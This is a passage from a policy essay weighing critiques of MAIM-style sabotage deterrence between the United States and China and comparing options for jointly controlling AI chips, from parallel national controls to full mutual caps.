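These conflicts would matter less if mutual deterrence were stable and nobody had to carry out the threats, but many of MAIM's critics doubt that it would be stable. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique for RAND in March 2025, which Mazarr restated in a later essay. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that they could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

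A missile launch is easy to detect, but an AI project may be hidden underground or spread over many sites, and outsiders may misjudge the capabilities of one they can see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that governments cannot count AI as easily as planes and missiles, so two rivals might each believe they would win a war. A secret cyberattack would make this worse, because the victim could enter a crisis without knowing that its systems had already failed.

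*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, finds the argument for deterrence circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to let governments demand inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so spies can already see a good deal, and that inspections could take over later. This answers the objection for now, but laboratories that fear sabotage will tighten their security.

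MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would link deterrence and denial more closely, since both would rely on chip accounting. But governments could then also use those accounts to justify an attack, so each would have a reason to falsify its own.

AI improves in small steps, so a government could approach superintelligence without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja defend automated AI research as a red line, and argue that if talks fail, early and limited sabotage can itself show a rival that it has gone too far. That could work between governments that want nothing else from each other, but if they are also running a joint system for tracking chips, each act of sabotage would damage it.

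MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both kept making progress. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, but calls the sample limited. Hendrycks and Khoja are content with delay. For joint denial, though, years of routine sabotage may be worse than one short crisis.

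A threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer risking American dominance to carrying out sabotage. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM also works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it, and there may always be someone who has not heard of the rules or does not accept them.

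Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even without MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders would make those attacks less chaotic. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less convincing against those who offer other ways to prevent the same war.

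RAND researchers have proposed two approaches. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to coordinate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry able to withstand attacks, without trying to win the race or slow it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a third approach, in which a leading country reassures its rivals, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for its AI models. Current training methods do not reliably make models follow such rules, and rivals cannot yet verify that they do.

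Mazarr's plan removes the threat that would spoil joint enforcement. But he also favours hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, which would make chips harder to count. The two governments could still track exports, but concealment at home would rule out the mutual inventories that a cap on AI development requires.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. Together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. They also imply a 42 percent chance of serious attacks and about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and Washington does not back down. These estimates are one researcher's guesses. If they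 are roughly right, two in five sabotage campaigns would end without a settlement, and in those cases the two governments would have to enforce chip controls together during an open conflict.

### Which version could survive a hostile relationship

| Version | What each power must show the other | What sabotage would do to it | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parallel national controls** | Nothing | Little, since each acts for its own reasons | Each may still supply its own |
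| **Narrow pact on non-state actors** | Tips about particular groups and missing chips | Make tips less believable, but leave national laws in place | Little conflict, since neither wants to arm terrorists |
| **Full mutual caps** | Every large cluster and what it is doing | Probably end the agreement | Banned from the frontier too, so each power loses its spare capacity |

Parallel national controls are the least exposed to these conflicts. Each government would guard its own chips and models and prosecute its own smugglers, much as Resolution 1540 requires governments to do with nuclear material. Neither would have to give the other an inventory or believe its warnings, and an attack on a data centre would give neither a reason to stop. But each would deny chips only to those it already wanted to deny, so this approach would do nothing about Iran.

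A narrow pact on non-state actors would add common definitions, a channel for tips and perhaps shared standards for testing models. It needs only a little trust, and the warhead locks suggest that enemies can cooperate in this way. But two countries may not be enough. Jane Vaynman, who developed the theory of superpower collusion with Andrew Coe, now doubts that the model transfers to AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe argue that too many countries and companies matter in AI for a two-power arrangement like the one behind the NPT. They prefer a wider cartel of leading states and companies, mainly to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Their objection is weaker for chips than for models, because two countries hold most of the chips while many companies can publish models.

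Full mutual caps are the most exposed, because inspectors would have to count the chips that an attacker would most want to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China. In its example, they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Both countries gain from lower risks and costs, but each would gain more by secretly advancing. Between equals, the agreement holds only if a lead must be about seven months or longer to be decisive. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about what each side values. If a few weeks' lead were enough, as people who believe in a very fast intelligence recursion expect, neither side could safely sign.

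Caps could also reduce the danger of sabotage in a way that the looser versions could not, because if both governments kept to them for several years, neither would have an AI project that the other badly wanted to destroy. The hardest period would be the beginning, when each had handed over its inventory but did not yet know whether the other would comply.
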